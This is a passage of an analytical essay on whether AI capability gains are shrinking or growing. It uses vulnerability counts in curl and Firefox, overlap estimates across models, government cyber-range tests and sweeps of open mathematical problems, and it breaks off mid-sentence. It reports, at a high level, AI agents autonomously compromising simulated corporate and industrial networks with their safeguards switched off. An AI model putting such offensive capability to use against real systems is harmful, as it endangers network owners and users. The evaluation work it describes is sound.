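The results so far don't show that all the old flaws in either Firefox or curl have been found. The flaws found include old ones in both programs. The counts for curl's releases were 18 flaws in June, nine in September and 22 in October, so they haven't declined steadily. September's count was low partly because curl's maintainers took a break from accepting vulnerability reports in July.

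AI is also changing the number of new flaws. Curl's developers use AI tools to review proposed changes before accepting them, and Mozilla plans to scan changes to Firefox as they arrive. Both practices should leave fewer flaws for later models to find. But Stenberg has also seen a steep rise in contributions written partly with AI, which are not always of good quality and could add flaws. Curl's maintainers try to work out when each vulnerability entered the code, so someone could separate old flaws from new ones.

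### Estimating what remains from overlap

If several models search the same code separately, the overlap between their lists of flaws gives a clue to how many they have all missed. The less the lists overlap, the more flaws probably remain.

Echo, a software security company, gave three models the same harness and the same code from three widely used open-source projects. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo reduced 446 raw findings to 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's findings, 20 appeared in two models' findings, and one appeared in all three.

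The statistician Anne Chao developed a method for estimating the number of unseen species from counts like these. Suppose there are N issues in all, and each model has the same chance p of finding each one, whatever the others do. The expected numbers of issues that one model, two models and no model will find are

f₁ = 3N·p·(1 − p)²

f₂ = 3N·p²·(1 − p)

f₀ = N·(1 − p)³

Squaring f₁ and dividing by three times f₂ gets rid of p and leaves the number that every model missed:

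f₀ = f₁² / (3·f₂)

With Echo's figures, this is 100² / 60, or about 167. Adding the 121 known issues gives a total of about 290. The same figures imply that p is one-sixth, so all three models should have found one or two issues in common. They found one, so the simple model fits, although three counts are a weak test of it.

The estimate also shows that comparing the number of issues each model finds can be misleading. If these models had searched in turn, with maintainers fixing everything before the next one started, the first would have found about 48 issues, the second 40, the third 33 and a fourth 28. Each would have found about a sixth fewer than the one before, although all the models are equally good. To match the first model's 48, the fourth would need a 29% chance of finding each remaining issue instead of 17%. Mythos was in something like the fourth model's position when it searched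 curl.

#### Why the total could be far off

False alarms raise the estimate. Two models are unlikely to report the same nonexistent flaw, so most false alarms are among the issues that only one model found, and the formula squares the number of those issues. Echo tested the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical, and 13 of them didn't work at all (Smith, 2026, in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*). If the same share of the 100 issues that only one model found were false, 76 would remain, and the estimated total would fall from about 290 to about 190.

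The estimate is lower when some issues are harder to find than others. If the code also contained 500 very obscure issues, each with a 1% chance of being found by any one model, they would contribute about 15 of the 100 single finds and almost none of the double ones. The true total would then be about 730, but the formula would still give 290. Statisticians therefore usually treat Chao's figure as a lower bound, provided the finds are real.

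The models may also look in different places. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith about one flaw that only Mythos caught. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol checked it for a different type of attack. If models split up the code this way, their lists can have little in common even when few flaws remain, and the estimate will be too high. The opposite happens when people run copies of the same tool. In the October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) linked duplicate reports at curl to this habit. Such duplicates would make the code look cleaner than it is, because they reveal little about what a different tool would find.

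Echo ran each model only once on each project. Mythos's findings might have differed almost as much between two runs as they did from GPT-5.6 Sol's, in which case some of the variety came from chance. GLM-5.3 also wrote the test attacks that Echo used to check every model's findings, so a real flaw could have failed the test because GLM-5.3 couldn't write an attack that demonstrated it.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the issues that models of this kind have some chance of finding, because a flaw that none of them could recognize doesn't affect how much their findings overlap. Overlap among current models can therefore suggest how many more issues they would find with more searching, but not how many the next generation will add.

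### What the next flaw costs

Security researchers knew about steeply diminishing returns before they had AI agents. Their main automated method was fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied fuzzing on nearly 300 open-source programs (*Fuzzing*, 2020). They found that twice as many machines could find the same known bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time required exponentially more machines, so each extra bug might require twice as many.

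This can happen if some flaws are many times harder to find than others. Suppose the easiest flaw takes one hour of machine time to find on average, the next two, the next four, and so on. After about 1,000 hours, a tester will have found roughly ten flaws. The eleventh will take about another 1,000 hours, and the twelfth another 2,000.

Each time spending doubles, the tool finds roughly one more flaw, so the total has no ceiling. But a tester who stopped after the tenth might well think the tool had reached its limit.

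Such a curve also makes it hard to tell whether newer tools are only faster or can find flaws that older ones never could. If each generation of a tool works twice as fast as the last, it will find one more flaw on the same budget. The steps between generations are then equal, but the oldest tool could eventually have found everything the newest one finds.

AI agents may not follow this curve, because they read the code and form ideas about what could go wrong instead of trying inputs mostly at random. Mozilla found that its AI harness covered one critical part of Firefox much more thoroughly than fuzzing had. The jump from 22 bugs to 271 also seems too large to come from running the same search faster. If each doubling of effort had added no more than 22 bugs, finding another 271 would have taken at least 12 doublings, or more than 4,000 times the effort. Mozilla's account gives no budgets,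 but an increase that large within a few months is hard to believe. Together, the new model and harness probably reached bugs that the earlier setup would hardly ever have found.

### Logic bugs as a harder class

A fuzzer usually detects a flaw because the program crashes. With a logic bug, the program often runs normally but breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, and the rule may not be written down anywhere. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), by Marius Fleischer and colleagues, tested whether AI models could find these bugs.

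The researchers collected 21 logic bugs found between 2016 and 2026, nine of them in the database program SQLite and the rest in three programs for images and data compression. They gave each model the unrepaired code and three attempts at each bug. To score, a model had to supply an input that made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. Every model searched for the same bugs, so this test avoids the problem of later models searching cleaner code.

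*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives results for four of the nine models that had to work from the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Mythos 5 found none when the researchers had it steer a fuzzer instead of reading the code.

When the researchers told Mythos 5 which rule the program was breaking, it found 20 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code. Nearly all of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the program was meant to do. Models seem to find more bugs of this kind mainly by better understanding what the programmer intended, and more searching without that understanding would probably help little.

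From one model to the next, the number of bugs found rose by four, six and four, with no clear trend. On the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, the same gains are 1.8, 1.3 and 0.8, which looks like a steady decline. But the first gain depends heavily on Sonnet 4.5 having found only one bug. If it had found three, that gain would have been the smallest, at 0.6. The four models also aren't four successive generations, since Sonnet is a smaller and cheaper line than Opus and the researchers tested five other models as well.

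Newer models may have an advantage because their training data could include more about these bugs. The researchers checked for this by asking each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code, but training might still influence a model that can't recall a bug on request. A separate search for unknown bugs avoids this problem. It found previously undisclosed logic bugs in macOS, a part of Linux, the Rust compiler and Caliptra, a hardware security project. The fixed test can measure little further progress, since Mythos 5.2 missed only six of the 21 bugs.

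## Simulated network attacks as fixed tests

In real software, maintainers fix the flaws each model finds, so the next model faces a different test. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network with weaknesses, avoids this problem because each model starts on an identical copy. The model begins with access to the network and has to reach a goal, such as control of every machine.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs several of these ranges. One is The Last Ones, a company network of about 20 machines. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. The time is an estimate, but it gives a measure of the range's difficulty that doesn't depend on which models succeed.

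Because the steps come in order, AISI can plot how far each model gets against the number of tokens it uses. The chart can show whether a new model only uses fewer tokens to reach the step where its predecessor stopped, or gets past that step.

### Steps completed on The Last Ones

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compared nine models on this range, most of them with up to 100 million tokens per run. A 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

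The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a later version of the chart, which shows both kinds of improvement. Newer models complete more of the attack with the same number of tokens, and they keep making progress after older models such as GPT-4o have levelled off.

A model that reaches the early steps with fewer tokens doesn't always get further overall. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5.

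The chart's token axis is logarithmic, so returns per dollar can fall even if the curve never levels off. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

When a model does stall, the cause is often unclear. It may lack the skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan, and AISI notes that it's not possible to tell which from the curves alone. A better harness might help with the second problem.

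A model that gets stuck partway through a test also can't show its skill at the later steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. But AISI reports that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

For the same reason, the steps are a poor measure of progress. Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, but most of that lead came from its three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, and its other seven runs averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Perhaps a few steps are hard and the rest are fairly easy for a model that gets past them. If so, a model could gain a dozen steps from a small improvement at one of the hard steps and none from a large improvement elsewhere.

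#### Two versions of one model

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to its partners. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

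Ten attempts are too few to measure how much the newer version improved at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as three successes against six would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

The choice of version also affects comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some people had judged Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they used results from the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

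### From never to always on Zero Energy

By the end of the year, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to build and that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, expected it to hold "for a lot longer" than it did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find, so nobody knew beforehand whether an agent could get in.

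AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports the outcome for three OpenAI models. The run counts below come from Constantin, and the medians come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
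| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models. Automated protection ran on the simulated machines, but no person or AI system responded to the agents' activity. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. An error in the router's settings also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended.

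These conditions limit what the results imply about real networks. But if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the range in the same state as its successors did, the conditions don't explain why it failed and they succeeded.

Luck doesn't explain the difference either. An agent with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably above 78%. By the same standard, ten failures in a row would suggest a success rate below 26%.

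#### Could more money have closed the gap?

A run of failures can't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail at every budget. If it had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. In that case, part of the improvement would be in reliability, as in McFadyen and colleagues' tests.

Spending more on running a weaker model can sometimes make up for its weakness. XBOW, a security company, tested Mythos Preview against other models on its own benchmarks. The Decoder reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 could often match or beat Mythos Preview, still at lower cost, if XBOW gave the agent more time. But on one protective layer of the Chromium browser, Mythos Preview found real vulnerabilities where earlier models had produced only false alarms. In such cases, spending more on the weaker model may only produce more false alarms.

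Greater reach is the more likely explanation on Zero Energy because of how the newer models worked. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. Those ranges had planted weaknesses, so they may not have required it. Even so, an agent that can't do original research is unlikely to get through a network with no planted route just by trying more often.

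Running GPT-5.6 Sol again with several times the budget would be a more direct test. If it still failed every time, the case for greater reach would be much stronger. If it began to succeed, the gap between the models would be partly due to budget.

### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Even if Zero Energy proves that reach rose, it can't show by how much. Suppose a test has a height of 10, and any model with a reach of at least 10 always passes it. Here are three possible histories of four successive models:

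| Pattern | Reach of each model | Steps between models | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking steps | 2, 9, 12, 13 | 7, 3, 1 | Fail, fail, pass, pass |
| Equal steps | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 4, 4, 4 | Fail, fail, pass, pass |
| Growing steps | 7, 8, 11, 19 | 1, 3, 8 | Fail, fail, pass, pass |

All three histories produce the same results on the first test. On a second test, with a height of 14, only the last model in the history with shrinking steps would fail. A third, at 18, would separate equal steps from growing ones. But this works only if we know how far apart the tests are. Zero Energy is clearly harder than The Last Ones, since it has better defences and no planted route, but we can't tell from this whether the gap between them is large or small compared with the gap between two models.

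A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Zero Energy went from too hard to be useful to saturated in one model generation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained nothing further. GPT-6.2 Astra was still clearly more efficient than GPT-6 Astra, with a 61% lower median cost and a 64% lower median time, so the flat score doesn't mean that progress suddenly stopped. GPT-6.2 Astra may also be able to complete much harder attacks, or no harder ones, but its score on this range would be the same either way.

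In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests. The success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% on evasion. Including Zero Energy, the improvement between the two models was one, six, 15 or 100 percentage points, depending on the test.

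The six-point gain was the largest possible, because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only six points below the maximum. The one-point gain is better evidence of slow progress, since both models scored far below the maximum, and it suggests that this skill hardly improved. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so some harder tests remain unsolved.

#### Acceleration that old tests missed

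Saturated benchmarks can hide unusually large gains as easily as small ones. When Mythos Preview came out, many of the benchmarks used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked similar. Epoch AI then combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, a jump the older tests could not measure, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The 90% confidence intervals overlap (three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five months for GPT-5.5), so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

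The same thing happened to AISI's measure of how long a cybersecurity task a model can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026, the estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, but they saturated the tasks, so how long a task they could complete was very uncertain. AISI could not say whether they marked a new trend.

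Some of the earlier acceleration may reflect the estimates rather than a real change in pace. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had given eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace in 2025 could already have been faster.

#### Replacing a saturated test

Evaluators usually respond to saturation by writing harder tests, and they have to do so more and more often. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Models that keep beating new tests are still improving, but how quickly they beat each one depends partly on how hard evaluators made it. If each test is only slightly too hard for current models, even small improvements will be enough to beat it.

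Updating an old test with new problems can make it useful again for comparing models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for that model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. But on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored only 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. Either way, a later model could score much higher on the rebuilt version. To measure the gain from one model to the next, though, evaluators would have to test both models on the same flaws.

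The real maximum score can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym is a related benchmark, and its creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws probably allow the kind of exploit it requires. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. If the creators' estimate applies to the version OpenAI used, the model solved about 61% to 71% of the tasks that can be solved.

#### How spending limits change the steps

AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that an evaluator's token limit also affects how fast the best models seem to improve. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its 12 successful runs. Its score would have fallen from 100% to 50% or less, and its gap over GPT-5.6 Sol would have shrunk by at least half, even though neither model had changed.

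## Lists of open mathematical problems

Mathematicians were writing lists of unsolved problems long before AI models existed, so the problems don't cluster just above what current models can do, whereas the builders of a cyber range have to guess how hard to make it and can guess too low. A list written in advance also has a fixed number of problems, so researchers can count the failures.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that companies often don't disclose what they spent or how much mathematicians helped, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom also complain that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems.

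OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, and gave the cost of the tokens that led to them. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that it did not give the number of problems the model had failed to solve. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. Readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the company tried 500 problems or 12.

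The number of problems attempted matters even more when someone compares two generations. Suppose a company announces 10 solutions with one model and 20 with the next. If it tried 200 problems the first time and 2,000 the second, its success rate fell from 5% to 1%.

Suppose three successive models each try every open problem on a list of 1,000, with the same budget for each problem. A model's yield is the number of problems it solves that earlier models left unsolved. The yield is declining if the models solve 50, 30 and 15 new problems, and rising if they solve 50, 80 and 120. Even a steady yield of 50 would mean that each later model solved problems its predecessors had failed on. The yields also depend on how many problems the list has at each level of difficulty, which its compiler didn't plan.

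### The Erdős problems, model by model

The best-known list for this purpose is the website erdosproblems.com. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, launched it in 2023 to track which of Paul Erdős's problems were still open. According to Quanta Magazine, the status of 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, though people had solved some of them years earlier.

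AI models helped with the search for old solutions before they found new ones. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used to look through the literature by hand, and then tried asking ChatGPT. It pointed him to a reference. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work for OpenAI, went on to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

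Tao started a web page to track AI's contributions. According to a passage of the same article quoted by Human Progress, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly through literature searches. In at least two cases, a model had found an original proof with little human input. Tao's count of about 50, which Cunningham and Shetty quote, is probably lower because he left out problems for which AI had only found an existing proof.

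The first original proofs came with GPT-5.2. Before Liam Price and Kevin Barreto solved the divisibility problem in January, they thought they had solved problem 333. Barreto posted the proof early on Christmas morning, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had dealt with the problem in a 1977 paper.

The pair had also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Anyone who had described the problems honestly to the same model would have underestimated what it could solve, and might later have credited a new model with solutions that the old one could have found.

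The lull Tao described, when AI alone solved nothing new, did not last. Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to settle problem 1202, and in May he, Barreto, Tao and several others published a solution to problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The same month, OpenAI's internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture. By August 1, the early version of Astra had solved three more Erdős problems.

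The later problems were harder, at least by the usual signs. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, that were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. He put the unit distance conjecture on a list of the ten most important Erdős problems in April 2026, a month before the model disproved it, so the result could not have influenced his choice.

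#### Why the site's totals mislead

The number of open problems hardly shows any of this. Google DeepMind counted 700 in January and Tao about 600 a little later, but there were 652 in August, mainly because Bloom kept adding problems. The site had nearly 1,000 problems in total in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 1,217 a year later. If Bloom added 200 problems a year and models solved 100, the number still open would rise.

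The dates are also unreliable. Bloom warns on the site that a problem may have been solved "weeks, months, or decades earlier" than its status changed. METR tried to get round this in *How much has discovery accelerated?* by using the year of the paper that Bloom cites for each solution. The resulting series speeds up in 2024 and again in 2026, when the number of solutions credited to AI rose sharply. METR calls the series very weak evidence and cannot explain the rise in 2024. The website may have contributed to it, since it drew attention to many problems that mathematicians had forgotten.

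Some mathematicians have also pulled back from the Erdős problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen of them, stopped trying because he saw no point once AI had started to solve them, and Tao has stepped back from the site's community. If fewer experts work on the list, AI's share of the solutions will rise even if the models stay the same. It would also be harder to tell whether people would have overtaken the models on a larger budget.

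### Google DeepMind's two sweeps

Trying a model on the whole list at once avoids most of these difficulties, because the researchers know what they tried. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on the 700 conjectures that Bloom's site then listed as open. An AI checker filtered out most of the bad solutions, and human experts judged those that remained.

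The team solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The success rate was 0.6% for new solutions, or 1.9% including the nine. Tao estimates that an AI tool succeeds on any given problem 1% or 2% of the time, which is close to the second figure and well above the first. The checker may also have discarded some correct proofs, which would make the model's true rate a little higher.

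In May, another DeepMind team ran a newer agent on 353 Erdős statements and announced that it had resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. The large apparent improvement, from 0.6% to 2.5%, is hard to interpret because the team worked from statements that volunteers had already translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and some problems had several statements.

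Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed the nine, which belong to seven problems. The agent unambiguously resolved four of the problems. Its result on a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density". It settled two of the three parts of a sixth, and only a variant of the seventh. Each sweep therefore settled four problems outright, but the second made about half as many attempts and came after other people had removed some of the easier problems. This suggests a modest improvement, though with only four successes each time, it could also be chance.

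### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from many areas of mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that they came from an internal model newer than Astra, which had gone on sale in early September. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts cover about 9% of them.

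Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People chose the problems, but steering the model through each proof can therefore have contributed very little to the results.

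The 372 include partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through many candidates. Most of the others proved a general statement. When the manuscripts came out, 42% had a complete proof in Lean.

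OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research of this kind.

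Three withdrawals make almost no difference to a rate of 9%, but they show that some of the results depend on one another. The release's proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions also uses two other new results from the same release. The 372 successes are therefore not all independent, and one good idea may have added several to the count.

#### Can 0.6% and 9% be compared?

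| Sweep | Tried | Announced | New and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 problems | 13 (1.9%) | 4 (0.6%) |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 statements | 9 (2.5%) | 4 problems (about 1%) |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 problems | 372 (9%) | About 234 (6%) |

The last column removes one obvious mismatch, since OpenAI's 9% includes partial progress and DeepMind's 0.6% doesn't. The gap is still about tenfold.

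Much of that could come from the choice of problems. DeepMind took every problem that Bloom's site listed as open, while OpenAI chose its own 4,000 from across mathematics. We don't know whether it favoured problems that looked suitable for the model. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45%. A different set of problems is a far more likely explanation for the fall to 9% than a sharp decline in the company's models.

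The choice could also have worked against OpenAI. Leech and colleagues note that the results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If OpenAI's model tried all 500, it made progress on 18% of them, twice its average rate. I would not expect that from a model that could only handle obscure problems.

The meaning of "open" differs too. Nine of the 13 problems that DeepMind's first sweep addressed had already been solved, but Bloom's site still listed them as open because nobody had noticed. This is less likely to happen with well-known problems, which many specialists follow. But a sweep of obscure problems can look much more successful than it was until someone searches the old journals.

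Budgets are even harder to compare. OpenAI's three-hour figure is an average for the problems on which the model got a result, and the failures may have taken longer. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 per problem on which it made progress. A company that sells computing at a profit also pays less for it than its customers do.

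Bookkeeping alone can't explain a tenfold difference, and the October model was very probably better than the Gemini agent of January. But the two sweeps can't show how much better it was, or whether the gains from one model to the next grew or shrank in between.

### Green, Smale and the Open Problems Project

In August, METR looked at several shorter lists that mathematicians had compiled for their own use. Together, the lists included three results from 2026 in which AI played a part.

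Two of the three were on a list of 100 problems that the number theorist Ben Green has circulated since 2018. METR found 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. After Green's last revision in December 2025, Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44, which is also Erdős problem 1202. Astra settled one half of Problem 100, and three mathematicians resolved Problem 90.

Three in about eight months is faster than before, but at the old rate that would still happen by chance about one time in eight. The two AI results come from an older and a newer OpenAI model, so one could call the second a new wave, though it accounts for only half a problem.

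The mathematician Stephen Smale published a list of 18 problems in 1998. METR counted five as resolved, one of them (the Jacobian conjecture) with AI. A single result can't show a second wave, and nobody has published how many of Smale's problems each model tried.

The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had no solutions credited to AI. People had resolved 13 of the problems by 2010 and four more since. At the pace since 2010, if AI had no effect, there would be about a five-in-six chance of no new resolutions in the first eight months of 2026. The lack of AI solutions may mean that the problems are hard for models, or that hardly anyone has tried them.

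METR also counted new combinatorics papers and found 743 posted in July, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. The doubling shows how much more people are writing with AI's help, but it doesn't measure how many of the papers matter.

### A second wave on Bloom's 68

In the summer of 2026, Bloom made a new selection that fits the purpose better. Epoch AI asked him for the unsolved Erdős problems he thought most interesting and difficult, and he chose about a tenth of those still open. These became 68 conjectures for a model to prove or disprove. A problem qualified only if its solution, written by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

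Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none later than 2022. They had to submit a complete proof in Lean. An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none.

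Astra's two successes against the other four models' zero do not look like luck, because Astra succeeded every time Epoch AI had it repeat the work. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved the other in all four. The other models failed all eight of their attempts, which would happen only one time in 256 if each attempt had an even chance of success. Astra could evidently do reliably what the others could rarely, if ever, do at that price.

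Writing Lean may have been part of the obstacle. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to build up a deep theorem missing from the language's standard library. A model could find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit before it finished translating it.

#### What more money bought

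Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and made some changes to the harness. Across all its attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five. So 11 times the money bought two and a half times as many solutions. This comparison slightly understates the return on the later spending, because some of it went on solving the same problems again. But returns clearly diminished within this one model.

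Most of the other conjectures looked out of Astra's reach. It made 172 attempts on 56 of them, between two and five on each, and every attempt failed. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time. The three problems that Astra solved in some attempts but not others are near the limit of what it can solve, and on this evidence that limit is not sharp.

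#### After the October release

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records solutions by anyone, with or without AI. By October 29, the total had risen from five to 17 in two months, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. The 12 newly solved problems were among 63 that Astra had failed to solve in attempts costing more than $200,000.

The second wave that Tao expected did occur on this list, and it was larger than the first. Astra resolved five of the 68 problems, or 7%. In the next two months, 12 of the remaining 63 were resolved, or 19%, even though the problems easiest for Astra had already been removed.

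The two waves happened under different conditions. Astra had to write its proofs in Lean, while the October model could leave that until later. Some of the 12 may have come from people, or from Astra after its release, when many more users could try it. OpenAI also hasn't said how much it spent on these problems, including the ones its model failed to solve. Any of these factors could have made the second wave larger even if the step between the models was no bigger.

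The 68 conjectures are also not fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom thinks it possible that one insight could settle all seven, though this would surprise him. Three others give different answers to the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. A proof of one would disprove the other two and add three to the total settled.

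The comparison could give a different result on Bloom's full list. The first wave there was about 50 problems, most of them obscure, and the latest full count is from August, before the October release. A later wave might have fewer problems overall but far more of the kind that Bloom chose for his 68.

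## Famous problems and how hard they were

Most of Bloom's 68 conjectures mean little to mathematicians in other fields. AI also settled several far more famous problems between May and November 2026, and these results are the hardest to reconcile with the apple-picking comparison.

### From unit distances to VP ≠ VNP

The unit distance conjecture was the first of these problems to be resolved. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows as n^(1+ε) for some fixed ε above zero. The mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first result by an autonomous AI that excited him for its own sake, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous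 math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

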